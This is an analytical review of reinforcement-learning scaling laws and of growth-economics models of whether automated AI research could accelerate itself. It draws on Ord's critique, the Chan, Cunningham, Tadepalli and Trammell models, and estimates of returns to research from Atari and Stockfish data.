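Scaling laws are harder to find in reinforcement learning than in pre-training because the model generates its own training data. Each update changes what the model tries next, and therefore what it can learn from. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that they first needed a stable training recipe. On easy problems, the model's answers quickly became too uniform unless the algorithm rewarded variety, but the same reward destabilised training on hard problems.

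They then asked how to spend a fixed number of attempts, C:

C = (problems per update) × (attempts per problem) × (number of updates)

With 32 problems per update and a budget of about a million attempts, a laboratory could make 8 attempts at each problem and update the model 4,096 times, or make 512 attempts at each and update it only 64 times. Across experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On easy problems the best number reached 512, and going as high as 2,048 didn't help.

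More attempts per problem helped for different reasons on easy and hard problems. They mainly made the model more reliable on problems it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, and helped it find rare successes on problems it solved at most one time in 16. For example, if the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 8 attempts include a success 8% of the time, but 128 attempts do so 72% of the time. But the best number of attempts was lower on the hard set. With very many attempts per problem, most of the compute was used on problems the model never solved, while using fewer left room for more updates on the problems where it had begun to succeed.

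The best number of attempts per problem also depended on the model and on how many problems it trained on. With only 500 problems, making 512 attempts at each led to overfitting, which limits Tan and colleagues' finding that reusing problems does almost no harm. Cheng and colleagues present their results as rules for dividing a compute budget, not as a universal scaling curve. A laboratory that divides its attempts badly would measure worse scaling than the method allows.

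### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for the capability it adds, and that most of its benefit comes from letting models reason for longer. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots scores on AIME, a maths competition for American school students, against training compute, and the other plots them against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that each axis covered a factor of about 100.

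Over that range, increasing inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points for inference and 16 or 17 for reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart showed the score rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning compute had to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so a 10-fold increase in the former would match about a 3-fold increase in the latter, and a 10,000-fold increase would match a 100-fold one.

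Ord then compared this with pre-training, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Citing Jones's Hex study and the research group Epoch AI, he took a hundredfold increase in training compute to be worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. To match those three orders of magnitude, reinforcement learning would need six, so a gain as large as one GPT generation would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

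The early gains from scaling reinforcement learning were cheap only because laboratories had started by spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, the total cost rises by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had already reached equal spending on the two in July 2025 and that other laboratories weren't far behind.

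His point about longer reasoning affects how many automated researchers a laboratory could run. He found that training let the first reasoning models make use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, and that the extra length contributed more to their improvement than the gain at a fixed length did. A laboratory pays for training once but for long reasoning every time it uses the model. If expert-level research took 30 times as many tokens, Chan and colleagues' 20 million researcher-equivalents would shrink to fewer than 700,000.

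The million-fold figure is much less certain than the slopes it comes from. In Jones's fit, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so a hundred times the training would replace about 225 times the search, not 1,000. Doubling the orders of magnitude means squaring that number, which gives about 50,000. Changing this one input therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of 20.

Measuring performance in percentage points also makes the slope look unusually bad. Ord's figures imply that ten times the reinforcement learning compute roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, which is somewhat lower than the factor of 2.5 to 3 in CoinRun.

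### The replies to Ord

One respondent accepted the slopes but said that they missed the purpose of the training. The respondent saw no reason to train a model to do what an existing model could do by thinking longer, but considered reinforcement learning worthwhile if it raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. The respondent also questioned whether Grok 4's pre-trained version, given 100 times the inference compute, would match the finished model. Ord answered that unlocking longer reasoning was part of his argument, and that the benefit still carried a cost at every use. They agreed on most of the mechanism, but the respondent expected customers to pay much more for longer and harder tasks, whereas Ord doubted that ordinary consumers would pay much more than ten times as much.

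Khatri and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Allowing longer attempts raised the performance ceiling, which fits Ord's view of where the gains come from. But better recipes also raised it, and a chart of one company's models can't show how much a different recipe would have improved them.

Another reply pointed out that scarce information does not by itself flatten the curve. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis without becoming flatter. The curve flattens only if information becomes scarcer as training goes on. Ord agreed, and suggested that answers growing longer during training could have this effect. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, average answer length rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If compute per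 step grows like that, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute gives only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope.

The same reply predicted that the gap would narrow because laboratories, which had at first found it cheaper to add compute than good problems, would invest more in problems as compute became the larger expense. Its guess was that reinforcement learning would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pre-training, instead of the three times that Ord's figures imply. An improvement equivalent to a GPT generation would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute.

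Results from 2026 rule out a general standstill but don't settle the dispute. Chan and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic's systems completed far more of the company's research on their own in August than in March. This fits the reply's expectation that models would take on longer tasks. It doesn't refute Ord, whose claim was about what compute contributes, because the count combines the effects of pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better algorithms. Ord also said that slower overall progress wasn't his main point.

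A sharper test would compare long reasoning with making repeated independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides a baseline by measuring language-model agents in Elo. An agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best gains exactly 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, because the best of ten attempts beats a single one at odds of ten to one. An agent that gains less than this from working longer would do better to start again, provided it can identify its best attempt.

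### What laboratories have not published

Public studies use much less compute than the leading laboratories now do. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had already used as many, on an older processor, to train R1-Zero, and that was only 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Companies often keep their training curves confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a frontier recipe is close to its performance limit or how much another tenfold increase in compute would improve the model.

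Zheng and colleagues note that there are few studies of scaling laws for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues list the biggest gaps in the data for models of self-improvement, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories and how laboratories divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. Two of these researchers add, in a note published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), that laboratories released a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026 but could release much more. Without more data, a forecaster can't tell whether a new model does well because of a better algorithm or a bigger budget.

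How pre-training affects reinforcement learning is also unclear. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), scaling laws for reinforcement learning take the starting model as given, so they don't show how more pre-training would change the curve. The paper studies this question with chess models that first learn from human play. If better pre-training raises both the initial performance and the maximum that reinforcement learning can reach, a flat reinforcement learning curve would limit a laboratory much less than it seems to.

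For automated algorithm research, the most important gap in the evidence is the range of tasks studied. The three main studies trained models mostly on short, self-contained problems that a program can check almost instantly, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-step agents to future work. An agent that improves learning algorithms may have to train a model before it finds out whether its idea worked. Each attempt would then use far more compute than writing a page of algebra, and might still return only one bit of feedback.

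## When does research that improves the researcher speed up?

The scaling curves so far show how much a model gains from more compute. Whether automated algorithm research accelerates also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much more research a better model can do. Most forecasts of self-improvement combine these factors in an equation from growth economics.

### The growth equation

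Ord traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe the growth of technology in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers at work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

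growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers working at the same time speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given team can achieve. Ord calls the duplication the "stepping-on-toes" effect and the rising difficulty the "fishing-out" effect.

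With a fixed team and a positive β, growth always slows. Under full automation, however, the AI systems are the researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume that their effective number rises in proportion to A. If E = kA, where k is a constant, then

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and every gain in A raises the growth rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so the loop accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

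If effort E and A both grow at steady rates, λ/β is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. A's growth rate, E^λ / A^β, can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of A. Researchers can therefore estimate r from history without knowing λ or β separately. If A doubled every 12 months while the number of researchers doubled every 18, r would be 1.5. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report on software progress with a fixed stock of hardware, uses this comparison as its central test.

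The table shows when A completes each doubling for three values of r. In every column, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings of A | Years, r = 0.67 (β = 1.5) | Years, r = 1 (β = 1) | Years, r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 74.8 | 10 | 3.3 |

When r is 1, A grows exponentially. When r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and A becomes infinite in the equation after about 3.4 years. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

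When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the feedback can still make progress much faster. With the same β of 1.5, a human team of fixed size would need about 98 years for five doublings, compared with 11 years for the loop. Progress can also be fast at a low r if the number of researchers grows for reasons other than the feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same equation to technology as a whole, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so r is about 0.3. In its conservative scenario for growth in AI research effort, the level of technology rises about 50-fold in a decade, which would otherwise take more than 300 years.

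The first jump in speed is separate from any later acceleration. Forethought expects that soon after full automation, a developer could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. This would raise k in the equation, multiplying the growth rate at every level of A without changing the exponent. A loop with r below 1 could therefore start with very fast progress and then slow down.

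### A worked example

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the loop might accelerate with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. That makes r about 1.39, and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The first nine doublings take

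4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months.

The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. The first nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern never stopped, the infinitely many doublings after that would fit into less than two more months.

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. Ord and the economist Karthik Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that historical data identify the ratio r = λ/β more directly than they identify λ or β. If we lower λ to 1 and keep r at 1.39, β becomes 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If we keep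 β at 1.01 instead, r falls to 0.99 and the loop doesn't accelerate.

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave experiment compute and training data out of their equation. In that equation, a thousand times as many researchers can test a thousand times as many ideas on the same machines. They omit data although they cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning can get round this shortage in maths and coding, but in fields such as biology, feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive real-world work.

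The example also leaves out waiting time. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. Laboratories might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by shortening training runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Some of the omissions make the forecast too slow. The example starts at the present pace and leaves out the jump that Forethought expects from a much larger workforce. It also holds hardware fixed, whereas Cunningham and colleagues add feedback loops in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data.

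### Where the scaling curve enters

By making research effort proportional to A, Chan and colleagues pass over two questions: how much more capable a better algorithm makes the model, and how much more research a more capable model does. Cunningham and colleagues give each its own elasticity. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

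The return to research is λ/β, as before. The research response is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The capability response is the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%. Chan and colleagues' version is the special case in which these two responses multiply to 1.

A scaling curve supplies only the capability response. Its slope gives that response directly if doubling A is worth as much as doubling training compute. (This fails if new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones.)

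We can't tell from the slope alone whether the curve is too shallow, because the slope changes with the measure, as it did between Elo and odds. If we replace a measure of capability with its square, the capability response doubles, the research response halves, and their product stays the same. This makes the dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad about whether intelligence has a metric on which it grows exponentially much less important, because any such metric would raise the capability response and lower the research response.

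The same curve can allow acceleration at one time and prevent it at another, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a project succeeds only if they get 30 steps right in a row. Research effort is the number of projects they complete. Capability is the odds of getting a single step right, and the capability response is 0.4, about the slope that Hilton and colleagues found for the odds of success in CoinRun. The return to research is 1.4. Each doubling of research effort therefore brings 1.4 doublings of A and 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 doublings of the odds.

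| | Unreliable researchers | Reliable researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of getting a step right | from 9 to 13.3 | from 99 to 146 |
| Chance of completing a project | from 4.2% to 11.3% | from 74% to 81% |
| Doublings of research effort gained | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Result | Loop accelerates | Loop slows down |

For the unreliable researchers, doubling effort leads to more than one further doubling. Most of their projects fail because of a single slip, so a modest gain in reliability nearly triples their output, and their research response is about 2.5. The reliable researchers already finish most of what they start, so their research response is about 0.25. They would have to take on harder projects to make better use of their skill.

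The slope still matters, because if we halve the capability response to 0.2, the unreliable researchers gain only 0.77 doublings of effort for each one they put in, and their loop slows down too. With a shallow curve, the loop needs a larger research response to speed up, so a shallow curve is evidence against acceleration. The strength of that evidence depends on the research response, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest of the three elasticities to measure.

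They suggest one way to approximate the research response while people and experiments still take up much of the budget. The approximation is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a 1% gain in capability is worth relative to 1% more copies. If that share is 10% and the two gains are worth the same, the research response is only 0.1. It would grow as laboratories spent more of their research budgets on running AI systems.

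### More copies or better ones

The three-part condition still treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. In his model, progress in AI increases both the share of tasks that AI can do and how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

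He finds that each effect needs its own return above 1, and that the outcome depends on the weaker one. If AI systems become cheaper to run but never learn new tasks, a huge automated workforce waits for people to finish their part. If they learn new tasks but become no cheaper to run, the laboratory must spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more work.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing too little of another. While people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, total research can't exceed 100 times what the human staff could do alone, even with unlimited AI labour. When their share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to 400 times. The loop can therefore keep accelerating without reaching full automation if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI labour keeps growing enough to bring research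 close to the rising limit.

In this model, a laboratory can't make up for a flat capability curve just by running more copies. Scaling curves therefore matter more here than in Chan and colleagues' equation, but they need to measure how quickly models learn to do new research tasks, which scores on a fixed set of problems may not track. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of experiment compute and training compute, so meeting both of his conditions wouldn't guarantee acceleration in practice.

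### When acceleration is only a spurt

All these calculations assume that elasticities stay constant as A rises. Economists favour this assumption because it makes the equations easy to solve, but there is little reason to expect it to hold across many doublings of A. In the 30-step example, the research response fell to a tenth of its earlier value as the researchers became reliable. In Khatri and colleagues' curves for reinforcement learning, the capability response falls towards zero as a model approaches its ceiling.

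A ceiling on one set of problems needn't mean a ceiling on capability in general. Cunningham and colleagues think the capability response has been roughly constant for a broad index of benchmarks, which has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must fall eventually, because algorithms will run into computational and physical limits. Ord adds that returns over any finite period can't show whether a process will go on to explode, since that depends on what happens at levels of A that nobody has reached.

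Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could accelerate for a while and then stall even though plenty of room for improvement remains. In their model, overall efficiency depends on two algorithms, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If a training run needs both and their costs add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ is the efficiency of the algorithm that AI doesn't improve and A₂ is the efficiency of the one that it does.

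Suppose a training run uses 1,000 units of compute, 500 for each of two algorithms. AI researchers repeatedly halve the compute needed by the one they work on, so the whole run uses 750 units, then 625, then 562.5. A rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and it can at most double while the other algorithm stays the same. If the first halving takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the growth rate of A keeps rising until month eight, then drops to zero. Someone measuring progress in month six would see the loop speeding up and find no sign in the data that it was about to stop.

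A low ceiling can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If the kernels already use 50% of what the chip can do, research can at most double their efficiency.

They expect AI to help most where researchers can test an improvement with little compute, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to evaluate. An early speedup in the work that takes little compute to test is therefore quite likely. Whether acceleration continues after that depends on whether AI also gets better at the work that takes a lot of compute to test.

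### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

The growth equation also makes the questionable assumption that a big enough workforce can produce progress at any speed, since E^λ has no upper limit even when λ is well below 1. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a team of engineers trying to speed up a factory's production of robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

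Trammell sees two obstacles of this kind in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten the sequence of steps within each one. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

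He therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Effective research effort is the smaller of the actual number of researchers and the number these tools can coordinate. If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the loop accelerates less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

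The objection applies to Chan and colleagues' example, in which the effective workforce grows about 360-fold during the tenfold speed-up. If the laboratory could instead coordinate at most eight times its initial number of researchers, the first three doublings would still take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. The next three would take 3.3, 6.7 and 13.4 months, because extra researchers would no longer add anything while improvements kept getting harder to find. This fixed limit is harsher than any of Trammell's cases, since he expects better tools to keep raising the limit, but it shows how early a limit could matter. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have validated these models against growth of a few per cent a year.

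Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once round the loop. For A to reach infinity in a finite time, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero. He considers this very unlikely, because each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum amount of time. If the generation time stops shrinking and each cycle still multiplies A by the same factor, growth settles into a faster exponential and later levels off. In Chan and colleagues' example, if every doubling needed at least one month, the acceleration would end at the seventh doubling. A would then grow steadily, by about 4,000-fold a year, until something else stopped it.

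It is hard to judge how soon coordination will become a limit for AI researchers. Copies of a model can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off increase in how many can work together. But copies share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a growing workforce would divide up the easily shared tasks first, so λ would fall as the workforce grew. These limits apply to the number of researchers, but AI research could also speed up because each researcher gets smarter.

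Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would separate the effect of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Historical growth rates can't separate them if, as Trammell thinks, coordination has usually kept up with the number of researchers. But if those rates put r below 1, the loop doesn't accelerate in his model either. If they put r above 1, whether it accelerates also depends on how quickly the limit on parallel work can rise.

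## How much research did sample-efficiency gains in games take?

To estimate the returns to research, r, we need to know how fast sample efficiency and research effort grew over the same years. Atari games provide a good record of efficiency because researchers have tested new reinforcement learning algorithms on the same games since 2015, and their papers usually show how the score rose with experience. Nobody kept a comparable record of research effort, so most estimates of it rely on counts of people who published papers.

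### Fewer frames for the same score

The standard Atari benchmark has 57 games. Researchers rescale each game's score so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester's score as 100%, then take the median across the games. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses published training curves to find how many frames later programs needed to reach the median score of DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play most of these games from the screen.

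For the date of each paper, Dorner recorded the best sample efficiency achieved so far, even if that paper hadn't improved on it, so that periods without progress would slow the trend. He found that sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, a 20-fold gain in four years. The doubling time depends on the target score, and was 18 months for the score of C51, a stronger program from 2017.

Dorner also measured progress on simulated robots. Programs that received exact data on the robot's position and movement doubled their sample efficiency every 11 months on average, with a range of 5 to 24 months across individual tasks and target scores. Programs that learned from images doubled theirs every 5 months on average.

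Progress on Atari came in bursts, with hardly any in 2016. In 2017 researchers began to predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average, and several improvements quickly followed. The best sample efficiency in Dorner's data dates from 2018, and he found no improvement on it in 2020. He suggests that researchers may have used up most of the easy gains by the end of 2015 and then needed a breakthrough to make new ones possible.

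Some of the apparent progress came from a change of goal. In 2019 researchers became more interested in learning from very few frames, and two results from that year looked like big advances. Both essentially used Rainbow, an algorithm from 2017, with different settings. Rainbow could already learn from far fewer frames than its inventors had used, but researchers tuned it for that only once they cared about saving frames.

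Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects used more and more experience. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of continuous play, and the largest project of the next five years used 90 billion, or almost 48 years. (Dorner gives the first figure in hours, but at 60 frames a second it has to be days.) The best median score doubled every 12 months when programs could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half the progress in scores came from using more samples, and the other half from better algorithms and more computation.

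### What the records cost in computation

Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat the human baseline in all 57 games, but it needed 78 billion frames. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, cut this to 390 million with a program called MEME. The 200-fold saving depends on the games that took each program longest. Game by game, MEME needed between 9 and 721 times fewer frames than Agent57, with a median of 35.

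Agent57 learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, some of which explore more than others. It trains only the policy that produced each stretch of play, whereas MEME trains all 32 on every stretch. MEME also reuses stored experience more often and has a deeper network. These changes made learning less stable, so Kapturowski and colleagues added safeguards, such as ignoring updates that would push the network's estimates too far from those of an older copy. Much of the saving in frames therefore came from doing more computation per frame, although the 32 policies share most of one network, which limits the increase.

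If sample efficiency had doubled every 11 months, it would have improved about sevenfold in the two and a half years between the two programs. The actual gain was much larger, probably because the Agent57 team was trying to beat every game and had put little effort into saving frames.

Another benchmark, Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play per game. EfficientZero (2021) was the first program whose median score beat the human level within this budget. It learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead, so the network runs dozens of times for every move. BBF reached a similar level in 2023 without searching, by using a larger network and training it many times on each sample. A second version of EfficientZero raised the scores again in 2024. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such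 a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, and that two hours may not be enough to learn some games from scratch.

| Program | Target | Frames per game | Continuous play | Computation on each frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Best score it could reach | 200 million | 39 days | One update every 16 frames |
| Agent57 (2020) | Human level on all 57 games | 78 billion | 41 years | Trains one of 32 policies |
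| MEME (2022) | Human level on all 57 games | 390 million | 75 days | Trains all 32 policies and reuses experience more |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Best score within the budget | 400,000 | Under 2 hours | Searches ahead before every move |
| BBF (2023) | Best score within the budget | 400,000 | Under 2 hours | Two updates per frame on a larger network |

EfficientZero roughly matched DQN with 1/500 as many frames. That is nine doublings of sample efficiency in less than seven years, or one every nine months. The trend Dorner found therefore seems to have continued into the early 2020s, at least on these 26 games. But some recent work isn't aimed at saving frames, such as Zheng and colleagues' 2026 Craftax record.

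The savings in computation were much smaller. BBF also used a five-hundredth of DQN's frames, but it updated its network 32 times as often per frame, so it made about a sixteenth as many updates in total. Each update also took more computation because the network was larger, so BBF may not have saved any computation overall.

A laboratory can raise sample efficiency without inventing anything. In Rybkin and colleagues' fit for the OpenAI Gym tasks, sample efficiency more than doubles when the number of updates per sample rises from one to eight. That gain equals about a year of progress at Dorner's average pace for robots with exact data. But the extra updates take more computation, so they lower algorithmic efficiency, A.

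### From author counts to an estimate of r

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the 11-month doubling time from Dorner's trend for 2015 to 2019 as the growth rate of A. They measured effort by counting the distinct people with papers about reinforcement learning in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

Research effort, measured by the number of authors, doubled about every 18 months. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives an r of 1.66. This shortcut can be very inaccurate if the two haven't both been growing exponentially for a long time. For example, it gives an infinite r for a team of fixed size that keeps making progress, however hard improvements are to find.

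The estimate for reinforcement learning has this weakness because it rests on an average over four years, and r depends heavily on whether progress was steady or slowing during that time. Every case in the table below assumes that sample efficiency rises about 20-fold in four years, that the number of authors doubles every 18 months, and that λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth equation, is 1. The cases differ only in how fast progress was at the start.

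| Doubling time at the start | Doubling time after four years | Average doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 11 months | 11 months | 1.66 |
| 6 months | 15 months | 11 months | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 17 months | 11 months | 0.9 |

So the same average could come from a loop that accelerates or one that fades. We can't tell which row is closest from the bursts and pauses that Dorner reports.

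Erdil and colleagues deal with this by using a Bayesian method. They begin with very vague assumptions about λ and β (the exponent for how much harder improvements get to find), under which r has a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. They then work out how well each combination of values would explain the observed growth, allowing for luck in the timing of discoveries, and give more weight to the combinations that explain it better. For reinforcement learning, this gives a median of 1.58 and a 90% interval from 0.46 to 3.67. They applied the same method to three other kinds of software:

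| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r from dividing growth rates | r, Bayesian median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

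(The doubling times for authors follow from the other columns.) SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be made true, improved less than half as fast as reinforcement learning but have the highest r because the number of authors grew so slowly. Their two-year doubling time is very rough. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware doubled in speed every two years, and relied on a study which found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

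If we take the model at face value, the probability that r for reinforcement learning is above 1 is over 75%. But the model has four unknown parameters and the data consist of one growth rate, so nobody can check whether the model fits. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and say that even the wide intervals don't cover all the uncertainty.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. They say they measured research effort by the number of papers, although Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as the number of unique authors. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

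Chan and colleagues list the three 90% intervals without naming the fields. The interval from 1.069 to 3.212 must belong to language models, because Ho and Whitfill put that field's entire interval above 1. The interval from 0.380 to 2.708 almost certainly belongs to reinforcement learning, which leaves 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision. This assignment matches the order in which Ho and Whitfill discuss the fields, and reinforcement learning also had a wider interval than computer vision in the earlier study.

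### Better data from a chess engine

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a much more detailed history. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers called Fishtest and regularly measure the engine's Elo rating. Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 Elo as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests completed per day.

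Sample efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to the full history and got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests made progress only about 31% faster.

With an r of 0.83, increasing the number of tests by 23% a year would sustain long-run efficiency growth of about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that. On this model, the difference came from early gains being easier to find and from luck, including a jump in 2020 when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

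Reinforcement learning on Atari was also a young area in 2015, so its growth rate may include easy early gains. If dividing growth rates overstated r for Atari by the same factor as for chess, the true value would be about 0.6. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but a history of Atari research as detailed as Stockfish's could change the estimate by about that much.

The chess estimate measures effort in machine time rather than human labor, so we can't directly infer from it what more researchers would achieve. Developers may also run more tests when a line of work looks promising, in which case progress causes effort as well as resulting from it. And 0.83 is close enough to 1 that Erdil and colleagues can't rule out a value above 1.

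The Stockfish data do at least show that effort matters. If the number of tests had no influence on progress, Erdil and colleagues would have been very unlikely to find a pattern as strong as they did (p = 0.004). They couldn't establish the same for the whole US economy, even with 66 years of data, because productivity and the number of researchers had risen almost in step. They had only one growth rate for reinforcement learning, so they couldn't run the test there.

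### Who counts as a researcher, and which score counts as progress

Erdil and colleagues counted everyone in reinforcement learning, a field decades older than DQN, but for computer vision they counted only authors whose papers also dealt with deep learning. A count restricted to deep reinforcement learning would probably have grown faster because it would have started from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort means a lower r. If that count had doubled every 9 months, for instance, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 0.8 instead of 1.66.

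But a narrow count leaves out people whose ideas the field borrowed. MEME's network is based on NFNet, a design that set records in image recognition. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Language models rely on them, but the idea owes a lot to computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out such work doesn't bias the estimate of r if effort in the neighbouring fields grew at the same rate. The estimate is too low if that effort grew more slowly and too high if it grew faster.

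The choice of benchmark affects r just as much. With the number of authors doubling every 18 months, Dorner's Atari results give an r from 1.0 to 1.8, depending on the target score. His average for robots that learn from images would give 3.7, though this comparison is rough because the image-based results cover different years. None of these figures is obviously the right one for research in general.

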